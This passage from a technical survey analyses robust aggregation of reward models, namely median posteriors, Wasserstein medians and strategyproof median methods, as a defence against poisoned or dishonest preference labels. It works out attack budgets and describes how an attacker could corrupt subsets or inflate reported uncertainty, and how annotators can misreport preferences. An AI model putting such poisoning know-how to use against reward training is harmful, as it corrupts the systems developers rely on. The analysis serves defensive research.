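Even the exact figures are upper limits on the chance of a large error, because nine failed models would also have to err in roughly the same direction to produce one.

Applying the theorem to posteriors requires knowing how quickly a subset posterior concentrates around the truth. Minsker and colleagues show that for regular models with a fixed number of parameters, ε₀ is a constant times √(m/n), the usual error for a sample of n/m observations. They do not give the constant for any particular model, and those in the proof for the version with the power m are far too loose for practical use. With those constants, each subset needs tens of thousands of observations to rule out even the most wrong parameter values, but dividing 100,000 labels into twenty subsets leaves only 5,000 in each. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales but doesn't give a developer a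 usable numerical bound.

### Half of the subsets, none of the labels

The geometric median has a breakdown point of 1/2, measured as a share of the subsets, but Minsker and colleagues remark that the breakdown point of their method is in general 0, which is measured as a share of the observations.

In the worst case, one bad observation ruins the estimate from its subset. The theorem's guarantee then holds with up to κm bad observations out of n, a share of κm/n. As the dataset grows, each subset must grow too if its estimate is to become accurate, so m/n and the tolerated share both shrink towards zero. For 100,000 labels in twenty subsets, κ < 1/3 allows six bad labels, while the lemma alone allows nine. Minsker and colleagues argue that nothing better is possible without further assumptions about the data, the parameter or the outliers.

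With m = 2k + 1 subsets, the median posterior withstands k bad observations wherever they fall, so using more subsets raises the number it tolerates. Protecting 100,000 labels against 1,000 false ones would take 2,001 subsets of about 50 labels each. As a rule of thumb, Minsker and colleagues recommend at most about √n subsets, because with more, the median posterior overstates the uncertainty. For 100,000 labels, that limit is about 316 subsets, which can withstand 157 false labels, or 0.16% of the total. For ten million labels, the same rule allows for 1,580 false labels, or 0.016%.

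Counting one false label as one lost subset is too pessimistic for ordinary preference labels. Unlike a measurement, which can be wrong by any amount, a preference label can only favour one response or the other, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the score gap is never larger than 1 in magnitude. If A wins 90 out of 100 comparisons, flipping one of those wins lowers the estimated gap from 2.20 to 2.09, a drop of about a third of the estimate's standard error. A subset model can therefore be trained on a few false labels and still count as honest in the lemma.

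This does not protect a random split against an attacker with many labels. If false labels bias every subset model by the same amount b, the lemma limits the median's error only to a multiple of r + b. The figure of 1/2 is therefore useful only with a split that keeps the false labels together, such as the split by annotator.

### What splitting costs in accuracy

For simple estimators, the honest spread r is √m times the error of a pooled model trained on honest labels, and the lemma multiplies r by at least 1. With 20 subsets, the error bound is at least √20 ≈ 4.5 times the pooled model's error, even if no one attacks. With 10 of 21 models corrupted, the bound is (m + 1)/2 = 11 times the pooled model's error.

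The actual loss without an attack is much smaller than these guarantees allow. The proof only counts how many models are close to the truth, and ignores that their errors point in different directions and partly cancel. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median. An efficiency of 80% means that the median of the subset estimates is as accurate as the mean would be with 80% of the data. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives the efficiency for one-dimensional Gaussian data, and Dhar and Chaudhuri's *On Statistical Efficiency of Robust Estimators of Multivariate Location* gives values for higher dimensions.

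| Dimensions | Efficiency of the geometric median | Extra error compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 13% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 3% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.5% |

The coordinate-wise median stays at about 64% in every dimension. The figures are limits for a large number of inputs, so they are approximate for twenty models.

High efficiency depends on errors that spread evenly over many directions. Dhar and Chaudhuri first rescale the data so that its scatter is round. Without this step, the geometric median does worse if the errors vary mostly along a few directions. *The spatial distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related quantiles and depths* (2014) calculates the efficiency for random curves whose values at nearby points are correlated. Although a curve has infinitely many coordinates, the efficiency is 83% for Brownian motion. For related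 processes it ranges from 92% to 72%, and is lowest for the smoothest curves. Reward models probably behave more like these curves than like round Gaussian noise, since a model that overrates one flattering answer is likely to overrate similar ones. An efficiency of 72% would still add only 18% to the error.

The gap between guarantee and practice is large even in the simplest case. When Minsker worked out the constants for the geometric median of sixteen block means, the best bound at 99% confidence was about 17 times the typical error of the ordinary mean. Minsker and Strawn, in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, attribute the weakness of that bound to its "majority vote-type" proof, and for several broad classes of continuous distributions they replace it with

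error ≤ C × (√(T/n) + √(L × m/n))

Here T is the total variance over all directions, L is the largest variance in any one direction, and C is a constant that they do not calculate. The older bound multiplies all of T by m. With twenty subsets and 1,000 parameters that each have variance 1, the older bound is 141/√n and the new one is 36/√n, ignoring constants, compared with 32/√n for the ordinary mean. The result covers averages of clean data, so it supports the view that splitting adds little error when no one attacks, but not that this holds under attack.

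An idealised calculation gives an estimate of the error an attack adds. Suppose the honest models' errors all have length r and are at right angles to one another, as independent errors nearly are in a high-dimensional space. Suppose also that the corrupted models are all very far away in the same direction. The attacker then shifts the median by roughly αr/√(1 − 2α). The next table also includes the honest models' own error, for twenty models, and gives all values as multiples of the error of a pooled model trained on honest labels.

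| Corrupted models out of twenty | Limit from the lemma | Idealised error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

One corrupted model barely increases the median's error, while four increase it by about 60%. Near the breakdown point the guarantee is fairly realistic, and the attacker can cause an error several times larger than the pooled model's error without an attack. Since reinforcement learning can amplify a slight bias in the reward, a developer who wants protection against small shifts should aim to keep the number of corrupted subsets far below half.

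### Bias that every subset shares

Everything so far concerns random error, which differs from subset to subset. A small sample can also cause bias, an error in the same direction in every subset, and no median of the subset models removes it. Chen, Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Divide-and-Conquer Methods for Big Data Analysis*, likewise note that averaging may leave the bias as large as in a single subset.

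Penalties on large scores are a simple example. Suppose A wins 90% of 2,000 comparisons, and the training method includes a penalty equivalent to adding twenty imaginary comparisons, ten won by each response. The pooled model's score gap is ln(1,810/210) = 2.15, close to the 2.20 it would be without the penalty. If the data are split into twenty subsets of 100 comparisons, the same penalty reduces the gap in a typical subset to ln(100/20) = 1.61. The gaps of all twenty subset models centre on about 1.61, and so does their median.

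The power m happens to correct this particular bias. It makes 90 wins count as 1,800, so the prior has the same influence on a subset posterior as on the full one, and the gap returns to 2.15. A developer who trains ordinary reward models could get the same effect by dividing the penalty by m. But repeating labels adds no information. If a subset contains no comparisons on some rare topic, its model must extrapolate from other topics however often training repeats the data, and models that extrapolate in the same way will make the same mistakes.

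Skewed errors also cause bias, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) proves that the geometric median has the right centre if the distribution is elliptically symmetric (a stretched or rotated version of a round one). Averages of many observations approach such a shape, so larger subsets reduce this bias. Minsker and Strawn split the error into a bias that depends on the size of the subsets and a random part that depends on their number. Adding subsets of the same size reduces only the random part.

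Some error would remain even with unlimited data, for instance if no reward model of the chosen type could represent what people want. The lemma multiplies this part of r by its constant too. Minsker considers this a reason to prefer the geometric median to a simpler alternative, the metric median, which selects the model closest to a majority of the others. The metric median's guarantee has a constant of 3, while the geometric median's is close to 1 when few models are corrupted.

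### Simulations and survey data

Minsker and colleagues first tested the median posterior on estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Each dataset had 99 observations from a standard normal and one outlier, between 1 and 25 times as large as the largest of the others. The largest outliers are typically near 70, which moves the ordinary mean by 0.7, or seven times the standard deviation of the full posterior. They split the data into ten subsets and repeated the experiment 50 times. As the outlier grew, the share of runs in which the credible interval contained the true mean fell to zero for both the full posterior and consensus Monte Carlo, which averages draws from the subset posteriors. The median posterior maintained its coverage, with intervals only slightly wider than those of the full posterior. Without the power m, its intervals were too wide.

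A second simulation tested the rule that m must exceed twice the number of outliers. Minsker and colleagues split 1,000 observations, the last ten of which were enormous outliers, into between 16 and 60 subsets. They then compared the median posterior's interval with that of the full posterior after removing the outliers. The difference in length shrank once there were at least 22 subsets, stayed stable up to 38, and then grew again. The lower limit is close to the 21 subsets that the rule requires for ten outliers, and the stable range includes √1,000, which is about 32.

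Both simulations estimate a single number from well-behaved data with obvious outliers, which is the easiest case for any median. In preference data, the outliers would look like ordinary choices, and no value could be 70 standard deviations from the rest.

The third test used answers from about 28,000 people to nine yes-or-no questions in the General Social Survey, on subjects such as abortion, capital punishment and school prayer. Minsker and colleagues estimated the joint probabilities of the answers to each pair of questions, then measured how often a 95% interval contained the estimate from held-out test data.

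| | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average length of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 56% | 0.012 |
| Median posterior, 10 subsets | 89% | 0.028 |
| Median posterior, 20 subsets | 97% | 0.037 |

The comparison, in which the median posterior appears far more reliable, favours wide intervals because the test estimates have sampling error of their own. If each test set held a tenth of the respondents, as ten-fold cross-validation implies, that error would be three times the full posterior's, and a perfectly calibrated 95% interval for the true probability would contain the test estimate only about 46% of the time. The full posterior's 56% is therefore not evidence that it failed.

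No one had added outliers to the survey, so the test is better evidence of what is lost by splitting the data than of robustness. The median posterior ran at least eight times faster, but its intervals were 2.3 times as long as the full posterior's with ten subsets and 3.1 times as long with twenty, despite the power m. One likely reason is that the median posterior is a mixture, so disagreement between the subsets' centres widens it. The point estimate may lose much less accuracy than those intervals suggest, but a developer who used the intervals to judge how far to trust a reward would face two to three times the full posterior's uncertainty.

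## Medians under the Wasserstein distance

Computing the median posterior requires random draws from every subset posterior, which takes a long time for models with many parameters. Madrid Padilla, Fan and Lin (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Variational Bayes*, avoid this by replacing each subset posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, that an optimiser can fit quickly. They also replace the kernel distance between posteriors with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

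Their method, the variational median posterior, has four steps.

1. Split the n observations into m disjoint subsets.
2. Raise each subset's likelihood to the power m, as in the median posterior.
3. Choose a family of simple distributions and find the member that best matches each subset posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log ratio of the two densities).
4. Combine the m approximations by a median under the Wasserstein distance.

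The choice of family largely determines how much computation is needed. A Gaussian over 1,000 parameters has 500,500 separate variances and covariances. The mean-field family treats the parameters as independent, which leaves only the 1,000 variances. Mixtures of Gaussians need more computation but can represent a posterior with several peaks.

The fourth step allows two kinds of median. The geometric median is the distribution with the smallest sum of Wasserstein distances to the m approximations. The metric median is whichever of the m approximations has more than half of them within the smallest radius.

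Each median has a robustness theorem of the same form as the median posterior's. Each theorem assumes that fewer than a third of the subsets contain outliers and that the approximations from the other subsets are independent of one another.

| | Geometric median | Metric median |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted probability that an honest approximation is more than ε₀ from the truth | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| Stated limit on the median's distance from the truth | 1.52ε₀ | 3ε₀ |
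| Bound on the probability of exceeding that limit, for twenty clean subsets | 0.8% | 5.6% |

The theorems use the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two parameter values are by how much their predictions differ. Two reward models would be close in this sense if they predicted similar choices, whatever their weights.

### The constant 1.52

Madrid Padilla and colleagues derive both theorems from a two-part result by Minsker and colleagues. The part used for the metric median holds in any space with a distance, because its proof uses only the triangle inequality. The part used for the geometric median relies on the geometric lemma and therefore needs a Hilbert space, which distributions under the Wasserstein distance do not form. Two points in a Hilbert space have exactly one midpoint, but two distributions can have several. For example, if two Gaussians have variance 1 and are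 centred at 0 and 10, the Gaussian centred at 5 and an equal mixture of the original two are both at distance 5 from each. The proof therefore doesn't establish the constant 1.52 for the Wasserstein distance.

The triangle inequality gives a weaker bound that does hold. Let z be the truth, let D be the median's distance from z, and suppose that a share 1 − α of the inputs lies within r of z. Now compare each input's distance to the median with its distance to z. An honest input is at most r from z and at least D − r from the median, so the median is further from it by at least D − 2r. A corrupted input can be closer to the median than to z, but by no more than D. Since the median has the smallest sum of distances, these differences cannot add up to more than zero:

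(1 − α)(D − 2r) − αD ≤ 0

and therefore D ≤ 2r(1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

| Corrupted subset share α | Bound in a Hilbert space | Bound from the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 r | 2.00 r |
| 0.2 | 1.03 r | 2.67 r |
| 0.4 | 1.34 r | 6.00 r |
| 3/7 | 1.51 r | 8.00 r |
| 0.49 | 3.61 r | 51.00 r |

The proof sets α to 3/7, so the theorem for the geometric median holds with 8ε₀ in place of 1.52ε₀. The probability stays the same, because that part of the argument depends only on the number of failed subsets. *Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2025) has an expression of the same form in its breakdown proof.

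A better proof could not restore 1.52 for all distributions. Consider seven posteriors for a single parameter whose true value is 0. Three are corrupted and lie far to the right. The other four are honest and put almost all their probability at 0, but the first puts 1/10 at 10r, the second 1/100 at 100r, the third 1/1,000 at 1,000r and the fourth 1/10,000 at 10,000r. Each of these four is exactly r from the truth on average. Carlier and colleagues show that on a line, the cumulative probability of a Wasserstein median at each point is the ordinary median of the inputs' cumulative probabilities. Because the three corrupted posteriors lie so far to the right, this is always the lowest of the four honest values. The median therefore has as much probability beyond each point as the honest posterior with the most there, and its average distance from the truth is 3.7r. With wider gaps between the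 points and more subsets in the same proportions, the error approaches 8r, so the bound from the triangle inequality is the best possible at α = 3/7.

Gaussians do not have such tails, and the smaller constant applies to the centres of Gaussians with equal covariance, as shown below. For distributions in general, however, the geometric median has a better guarantee than the metric median only when α is below 1/4, so its advantage is much smaller than in a Hilbert space.

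Madrid Padilla and colleagues describe the geometric median as a weighted mixture of the subset approximations, another property carried over from Hilbert space. This holds for the kernel version but not always for the Wasserstein version. If three posteriors each put all their mass on a different corner of an equilateral triangle, the only Wasserstein median puts all its mass at the centre, which no mixture of the three can do.

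### The normal limit

Madrid Padilla and colleagues also prove a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the classical result that posteriors become Gaussian as data accumulate, for the metric median. If m stays fixed while n grows, the metric median approaches a Gaussian with covariance I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how precisely one observation determines the parameters. The theorem assumes independent observations from the model without outliers, a fixed number of parameters, a likelihood that varies smoothly near the true value, an invertible I, and approximations with bounded second moments.

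The theorem's Gaussian has covariance I⁻¹/n, which is that of a posterior based on all n observations, but it is centred on the metric median's mean. Because the metric median is one of the subset approximations, its mean comes from only n/m observations. When there are many parameters and the honest errors are nearly at right angles to one another, choosing the most central subset hardly improves accuracy. With twenty subsets, the error is then about 4.5 times that of a pooled model, and a 95% interval for a single parameter would contain the true value only about 34% of the time. The theorem therefore does not ensure valid uncertainty quantification, although Madrid Padilla and colleagues conclude that it does.

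The geometric median is much better in this respect because it uses all the subsets. With many parameters and scatter that is similar in all directions, its centre is nearly as accurate as the pooled estimate, so intervals of this width would have about the right coverage. With a single parameter, its efficiency is 64%, which reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 88%.

A further problem is that the mean-field family gives variances that are too small whenever parameters are correlated, because minimising this form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence matches the diagonal of the inverse covariance. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.9, each interval is only 44% as wide as it should be. This contradicts the theorem, according to which the limit has the correct variance for each parameter and ignores only the correlations.

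The second half of the theorem allows outliers in fewer than a third of the subsets and bounds the distance between the metric median's mean and the true parameter. It requires at least √n subsets, or 317 for 100,000 labels, whereas the first half keeps the number of subsets fixed as n grows. The theorem therefore doesn't establish normality and robustness in the same setting. Its proof also assumes that the distance between two parameter values is at most the Hellinger distance between their predictions. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the parameter distance is at least twice the Hellinger distance, so even this simple case needs a larger constant.

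### Tests with a single outlier

In their main simulation, Madrid Padilla and colleagues repeated the test used for the median posterior, with one outlier among 100 normal observations. When the outlier was large, the 80%, 90% and 95% intervals of the full posterior and of its variational approximation almost never contained the true mean. Coverage stayed close to the intended level for the median posterior and for its variational version, which was much faster to compute.

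The other tests used more complex models, but again only one outlier each.

- Datasets of 200 observations came from a mixture of two normal distributions. As the outlier grew, the ordinary approximation lost the shape of the mixture, while the median kept it.
- A topic model had 19 documents of about ten words each and one abnormally long document. The variational median recovered the topics about as well as the original median posterior.
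- The last test used bill measurements from 299 penguins and an artificial outlier five times the largest value. The ordinary approximation merged two species into one cluster, and the median separated them much better.

A single outlier can corrupt only one subset, so these tests do not measure robustness to attacks near the breakdown point. The topic-model test used the kernel algorithm of Minsker and colleagues, so it is not evidence for the Wasserstein median.

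The algorithm for Gaussians also has a weakness, because it takes a median of the means but a kind of average of the covariances. With one parameter, the combined standard deviation is the mean of the m standard deviations, so a single corrupted subset can make it arbitrarily large. The main simulation could not reveal this because the variance was known, which gave every subset the same standard deviation. An attacker on preference data could exploit the weakness by making all the labels in a subset favour the same response. The likelihood would then be nearly the same for a large score gap as for an enormous one, and only the prior would limit the width of that subset's posterior. The attack could therefore distort the reported uncertainty even though the reward estimate would stay robust.

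### General properties of Wasserstein medians

Carlier and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein median has the same breakdown point as the ordinary geometric median. According to Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, no method whose output shifts with its inputs can have a higher breakdown point, even when the inputs are distributions. They also prove that a single corrupted input can move a Wasserstein barycentre arbitrarily far. A barycentre minimises the sum of squared distances to the inputs and is the usual way to average distributions. Common variants that add entropy terms to simplify computation are just as vulnerable.

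The Wasserstein median is often not unique. For the two Gaussians centred at 0 and 10, the Gaussian centred at 5 is a median, and so is the mixture with peaks at 0 and 10. The single Gaussian represents a confident compromise, while the mixture represents an unresolved disagreement, so a developer who wants to use the uncertainty needs a rule to choose between them. For a single parameter, an odd number of equally weighted subsets guarantees a unique median.

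The median can also be far more concentrated than any of its inputs. With one parameter, at least one median has a density that never exceeds the highest density among the inputs. Carlier and colleagues show that this fails with two parameters. They place four thin rectangles of length ℓ and width w around a central point, like the arms of a cross with a gap in the middle, and spread one distribution evenly over each. Each input leaves the answer quite uncertain in one direction, but every median puts all its probability in the central square of side w, where no input puts any. With ℓ = 1 and w = 0.01, each input has a density of 100, while the median's density reaches at least 10,000.

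These results are for the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which is the average distance that mass travels. The distance of order 2 is the square root of the average squared distance, and it is popular because it has a simple formula for Gaussians. At order 1, the sum of distances is convex, so every local minimum is global, and linear programming can find one. Carlier and colleagues leave higher orders aside because the problem is no longer convex, so an algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best.

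### Two variants from 2026

The median loses accuracy on clean data because every input has the same influence on it, however close it is. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz (2026), in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data*, reduce this loss with a penalty for moving mass that grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold c and linearly beyond it. The result approaches the Wasserstein median as c shrinks to zero and the barycentre as c grows. For any fixed c, the breakdown point remains about 1/2.

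Applying the threshold to each bit of mass separately keeps the problem convex. An earlier proposal applied it to the order-2 distance between whole distributions, but that problem is not convex in general, and each distribution gets a single weight. With separate thresholds, a subset posterior that is wrong only in one tail can still contribute fully elsewhere.

For single numbers, the method is the classical Huber estimate, which is 95% efficient on Gaussian data if c is about 1.35 standard deviations, compared with 64% for the median. A developer would have to choose c relative to the spread of the honest models without knowing which models are honest. The gain over the geometric median would also be small for models that have many parameters and scatter about equally in all directions, since the geometric median is already very efficient in that case.

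Bonnet-Weill and colleagues want to limit how far a minority below the breakdown point can move the geometric median. They therefore add a penalty for distance from an anchor x₀ that the user chooses in advance:

minimise ‖y − x₀‖²/L + λ₁‖y − x₁‖ + … + λₘ‖y − xₘ‖

The λs are the inputs' weights, and a smaller L keeps the result closer to the anchor. If the weights sum to 1, the inputs exert a combined force of at most 1, while the penalty pulls the result back with a force of 2/L times its distance from the anchor. The result therefore stays within L/2 of the anchor, even if every input is corrupted. By a similar argument, an attacker who replaces a share α of the inputs can shift the result by at most αL. For reward models, the anchor could be a model trained on a small set of carefully checked labels.

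The drawback is that honest inputs cannot move the result further than L/2 either, even if all the subset models agree on a point beyond that distance. The limit on the attacker's influence also depends entirely on L, and a value large enough to leave honest models unaffected may allow a considerable shift. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extend the idea to distributions. In their version based on a linearised order-2 distance, the possible shift is again proportional to the attacker's share. Their version based on the order-1 distance has a weaker guarantee, which bounds the shift by a power of that share.

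### Two cases that reduce to the ordinary geometric median

Suppose that all m subset posteriors are Gaussians with the same covariance and differ only in their means. Let x be the geometric median of the means. The Gaussian with that covariance and mean x is then a Wasserstein median. Carlier and colleagues prove this for any distribution that one shifts to m different places, and the argument is short:

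1. Turning one Gaussian into another with the same covariance only requires moving every bit of mass by the difference between the means. The Wasserstein distance is therefore the distance between the means.
2. For any other distribution, with mean y, the Wasserstein distance to a subset posterior is at least the distance between their means, because mass cannot travel less on average than the mean moves.
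3. The sum of distances from that other distribution is therefore at least the sum of distances from y to the m means, which is smallest at x.

This case matters because it describes the large-sample limit. If the Gaussian limit holds, all the honest subset posteriors have nearly the same covariance, I⁻¹/n. The Wasserstein median is then a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the geometric median of the m subset estimates. These estimates are ordinary vectors, so the geometric lemma applies to them, and the constant of about 1.5 is valid for the median's centre. This result does not cover a corrupted posterior with a different covariance. But if a developer takes the geometric median of the means directly, the lemma's guarantee holds for the centre whatever the covariances are.

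The second case is an ordinary trained reward model, which has one set of weights and no posterior, so as a distribution it is a point mass, with all its probability at those weights. The sum of Wasserstein distances from any distribution to m point masses is the average, over that distribution, of the sum of distances to the m points. This average is smallest when all the probability lies on the geometric median. Unless all the models lie on one line, the only Wasserstein median is therefore a point mass at their geometric median, which Weiszfeld's iteration can compute without optimal transport.

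The Wasserstein distance thus matters only if the developer has a posterior for each subset and those posteriors differ in shape. Posteriors can differ in this way when samples are small or several solutions are plausible. In such cases the Gaussian limit does not apply, the median may not be unique, and the general constant is 8 instead of 1.52.

### Why the Gaussian limit fails for neural networks

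Madrid Padilla and colleagues leave applying their method to Bayesian deep learning for future work. Their normal limit assumes a single best parameter value, a fixed number of parameters and, in effect, many observations for each parameter. Neural reward models meet none of these conditions.

A neural network does not have a single best set of weights, because different weights can produce exactly the same scores. Consider a tiny reward model with two hidden units and the score

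max(0, ux) + max(0, vx)

where x is the input. With (u, v) = (1, −1), the score is the absolute value of x, and swapping the two units to (−1, 1) gives the same score for every input. A layer of 1,000 hidden units can be reordered in 1,000! ways. The posterior therefore has many equally high peaks, and a Gaussian approximation will usually settle on one of them. If ten of twenty honest subset models learn (1, −1) and ten learn (−1, 1), every point between the two is a geometric median. One of these points is (0, 0), which gives every input a score of zero, although all twenty models agreed perfectly.

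Some changes to the weights, however large, do not affect the predicted preferences. In a network with hidden units of this kind, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every score unchanged. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. The Fisher information is zero in the directions of these changes, so it has no inverse, and the covariance I⁻¹/n in the theorem does not exist.

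The robustness theorems are less affected because they measure the distance between models by their predictions. The models at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) make the same predictions, so the distance between them is zero. But the algorithm for Gaussians combines the models' parameters, which are 2.8 apart. Taking the median over the models' scores would avoid this mismatch.

The second and third conditions concern size. In the classical limit, the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow, whereas developers usually train larger models when they have more data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on a subset of 5,000 labelled comparisons has 1.4 million parameters per comparison. Each comparison contributes curvature in only one direction of parameter space, so near the fitted model, 5,000 comparisons constrain at most 5,000 directions. In the remaining directions, the posterior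 is about as wide as the prior, and raising the likelihood to the power m does not change that.

Restricting the Bayesian analysis to the last layer helps, but may not help enough. The score is then a weighted sum of fixed features, which removes the problem of reordered units. LLaMA-7B has 4,096 such features, so 100,000 pooled labels provide about 24 labels per weight, but a subset of 5,000 provides only 1.2. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting argument implies that a weighted sum of 4,096 features in general position can almost certainly fit 5,000 comparisons perfectly, even if the labels are random. The likelihood then has no maximum, because scaling up the weights that achieve this fit always increases it. Only the prior keeps the weights finite, and the posterior is not close to the Gaussian limit. In this example, the limit may be a rough guide for a model trained on the pooled labels, but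 it fails for models trained on the subsets.

The Gaussian limit is much more plausible for a reward model with 100 fixed features, because each subset then has 50 labels per weight. If the comparisons vary in all 100 directions and no weighted sum of the features fits them perfectly, the Bradley–Terry loss has exactly one minimum. The subset posteriors should be close to Gaussians of similar shape, so their Wasserstein median is approximately the geometric median of twenty vectors of 100 weights, one per subset.

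## One reward estimate per annotator: the pessimistic median

When each subset holds the labels of a single annotator, the reward estimates differ because people want different things, which the theorems so far leave out. Some annotators may also answer dishonestly to pull the model towards their own taste. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address both problems by fitting one reward to each annotator and choosing a policy with a median of the fits. Their work is purely theoretical.

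In the paper's model, k annotators each label s comparisons, for a total of n = ks. Every response has d known features, and an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of those features. Each annotator has their own weights, which determine both how they answer, through the Bradley–Terry formula, and how much they benefit from the trained language model. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across all k annotators. A dishonest annotator answers as if their weights were different, and a method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by doing so, whatever the others answer.

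A strategyproof method can still be vulnerable to poisoning, because it only ensures that an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating their preferences. In this model, an attacker who wants harmful answers is a person with unusual weights, and their real preferences still influence the result.

### How one annotator misleads a sum of rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two annotators against Pessimistic Social Welfare, an earlier method that fits a reward to each person and adds the rewards up. Suppose response A has features (0.5, 0.5) and response B has features (0.75, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature, and the second only about the second.

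| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First annotator's reward if they pretend to dislike the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sum after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie switches the choice from A to B, which the first annotator prefers. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the policy that is best for the least satisfied annotator.

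The damage is far greater in a second example, where all the annotators but one like response A, and the last one gets nothing from A and almost nothing from B. This annotator claims a very strong liking for a feature that only B has and nobody cares about. The method then chooses B, and total welfare falls almost to zero. The example depends on the honest annotators having weak preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues cap the strength of each annotator's weights, and the liar claims the maximum, which equals the strength of all the others combined. If the others also had preferences as strong as the cap allows, one liar among fifty could not outweigh them.

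Both methods fit a separate reward to each annotator. A pooled reward model limits each annotator's influence by the number of labels they supply, but annotators still have an incentive to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes pooled training as an implicit Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others, and notes that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under it.

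### Why a strategyproof method can be k times worse

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, a voting rule with at least three possible outcomes is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets their favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any election can be recast as learning from preference labels, with one response per candidate, so the same limit applies to preference learning.

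The welfare lost to strategyproofness is clearest when people have different favourites but share a good second choice. Suppose each of ten annotators has a private favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and one further response is worth 0.99 to everybody, for a total value of 9.9. A dictator would choose their own favourite, with a total value of about 1, and picking the dictator at random would not help. The remaining kind of strategyproof rule chooses only between two fixed responses, which may both be worthless. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore achieves only 1/k of the best possible welfare, however many labels it has.

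### The pessimistic median in five steps

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption and accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, combines maximum-likelihood estimates (MLEs).

1. Fit a vector of d weights to each annotator's labels by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a confidence set around each fit, with a radius of about √(d/s). The set is wider in directions that the annotator's comparisons hardly covered.
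3. Pick one vector from each set and take their median. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

The fourth step makes the method pessimistic. If a feature's weight is positive in some possible medians and negative in others, pushing the feature in either direction might do harm, so the chosen policy tends to stay neutral on it.

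The third step uses a coordinate-wise median, not a geometric one. This suits the extra assumption that the average features a policy can produce form a box, meaning the developer can set each feature to any value in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature with a positive weight to its maximum and each feature with a negative weight to its minimum, so only the signs of the weights matter. Each feature becomes a separate majority vote between two options, in which nobody can gain by lying.

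Without the box, annotators can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose three annotators have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0.6), and are comparing responses A and B from the table. The coordinate-wise median is (1, 0.6), so A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.75. The first annotator prefers B, and if they answer as if their weights were (2, 0), the median becomes (2, 0.6) and B wins with 1.5 against 1.3. Features of text rarely vary independently enough to form a box, since a more detailed answer is usually also longer.

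Even with a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the fits contain sampling error. An annotator who slightly prefers short answers might appear, by chance, to prefer long ones, and could avoid that risk by exaggerating. The possible gain from misreporting is at most a constant times κ√(d/s), ignoring logarithms. The coverage factor κ is large if some policy would rely on features that hardly varied in the annotator's comparisons. Annotators cannot influence κ, which depends only on the comparisons the developer shows them. The guarantee covers only one annotator acting alone, and a group can sometimes manipulate a coordinate-wise median.

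*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does without the box by using annotators' estimated preferences to hold a separate vote on each choice the deployed model will face. Only the direction of each vote counts, so annotators gain nothing by exaggerating. But the paper assumes that the developer already knows everyone's reported preferences exactly and that the model always chooses between two options, whereas a language model can write any text.

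### How fast it converges

If everyone is honest, the loss in average reward compared with the best policy is at most

C₁ × √(d/k) + C₂ × κ* × k × √(d/s)

again ignoring logarithms. C₁ and C₂ are constants, and κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy alone, a weaker requirement than covering every policy. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimating the weights.

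With fifty annotators, 2,000 labels each and 100 features, the two square-root expressions, including the factor k, are 1.4 and 11.2. Halving both would take 200 annotators with 128,000 labels each, which is 256 times as much data in total. C₂ also grows with the limit on scores. It includes a factor of about 9.5 if no score exceeds 2 in absolute value, and about 150 if the limit is 5.

The factor k is probably larger than necessary. In each coordinate, the median's error is at most the largest single error, so a factor of √k is enough if every annotator's comparisons cover all the features equally well. But the bound has the factor k even when all the annotators have identical preferences, and pooling their labels would then be much more accurate.

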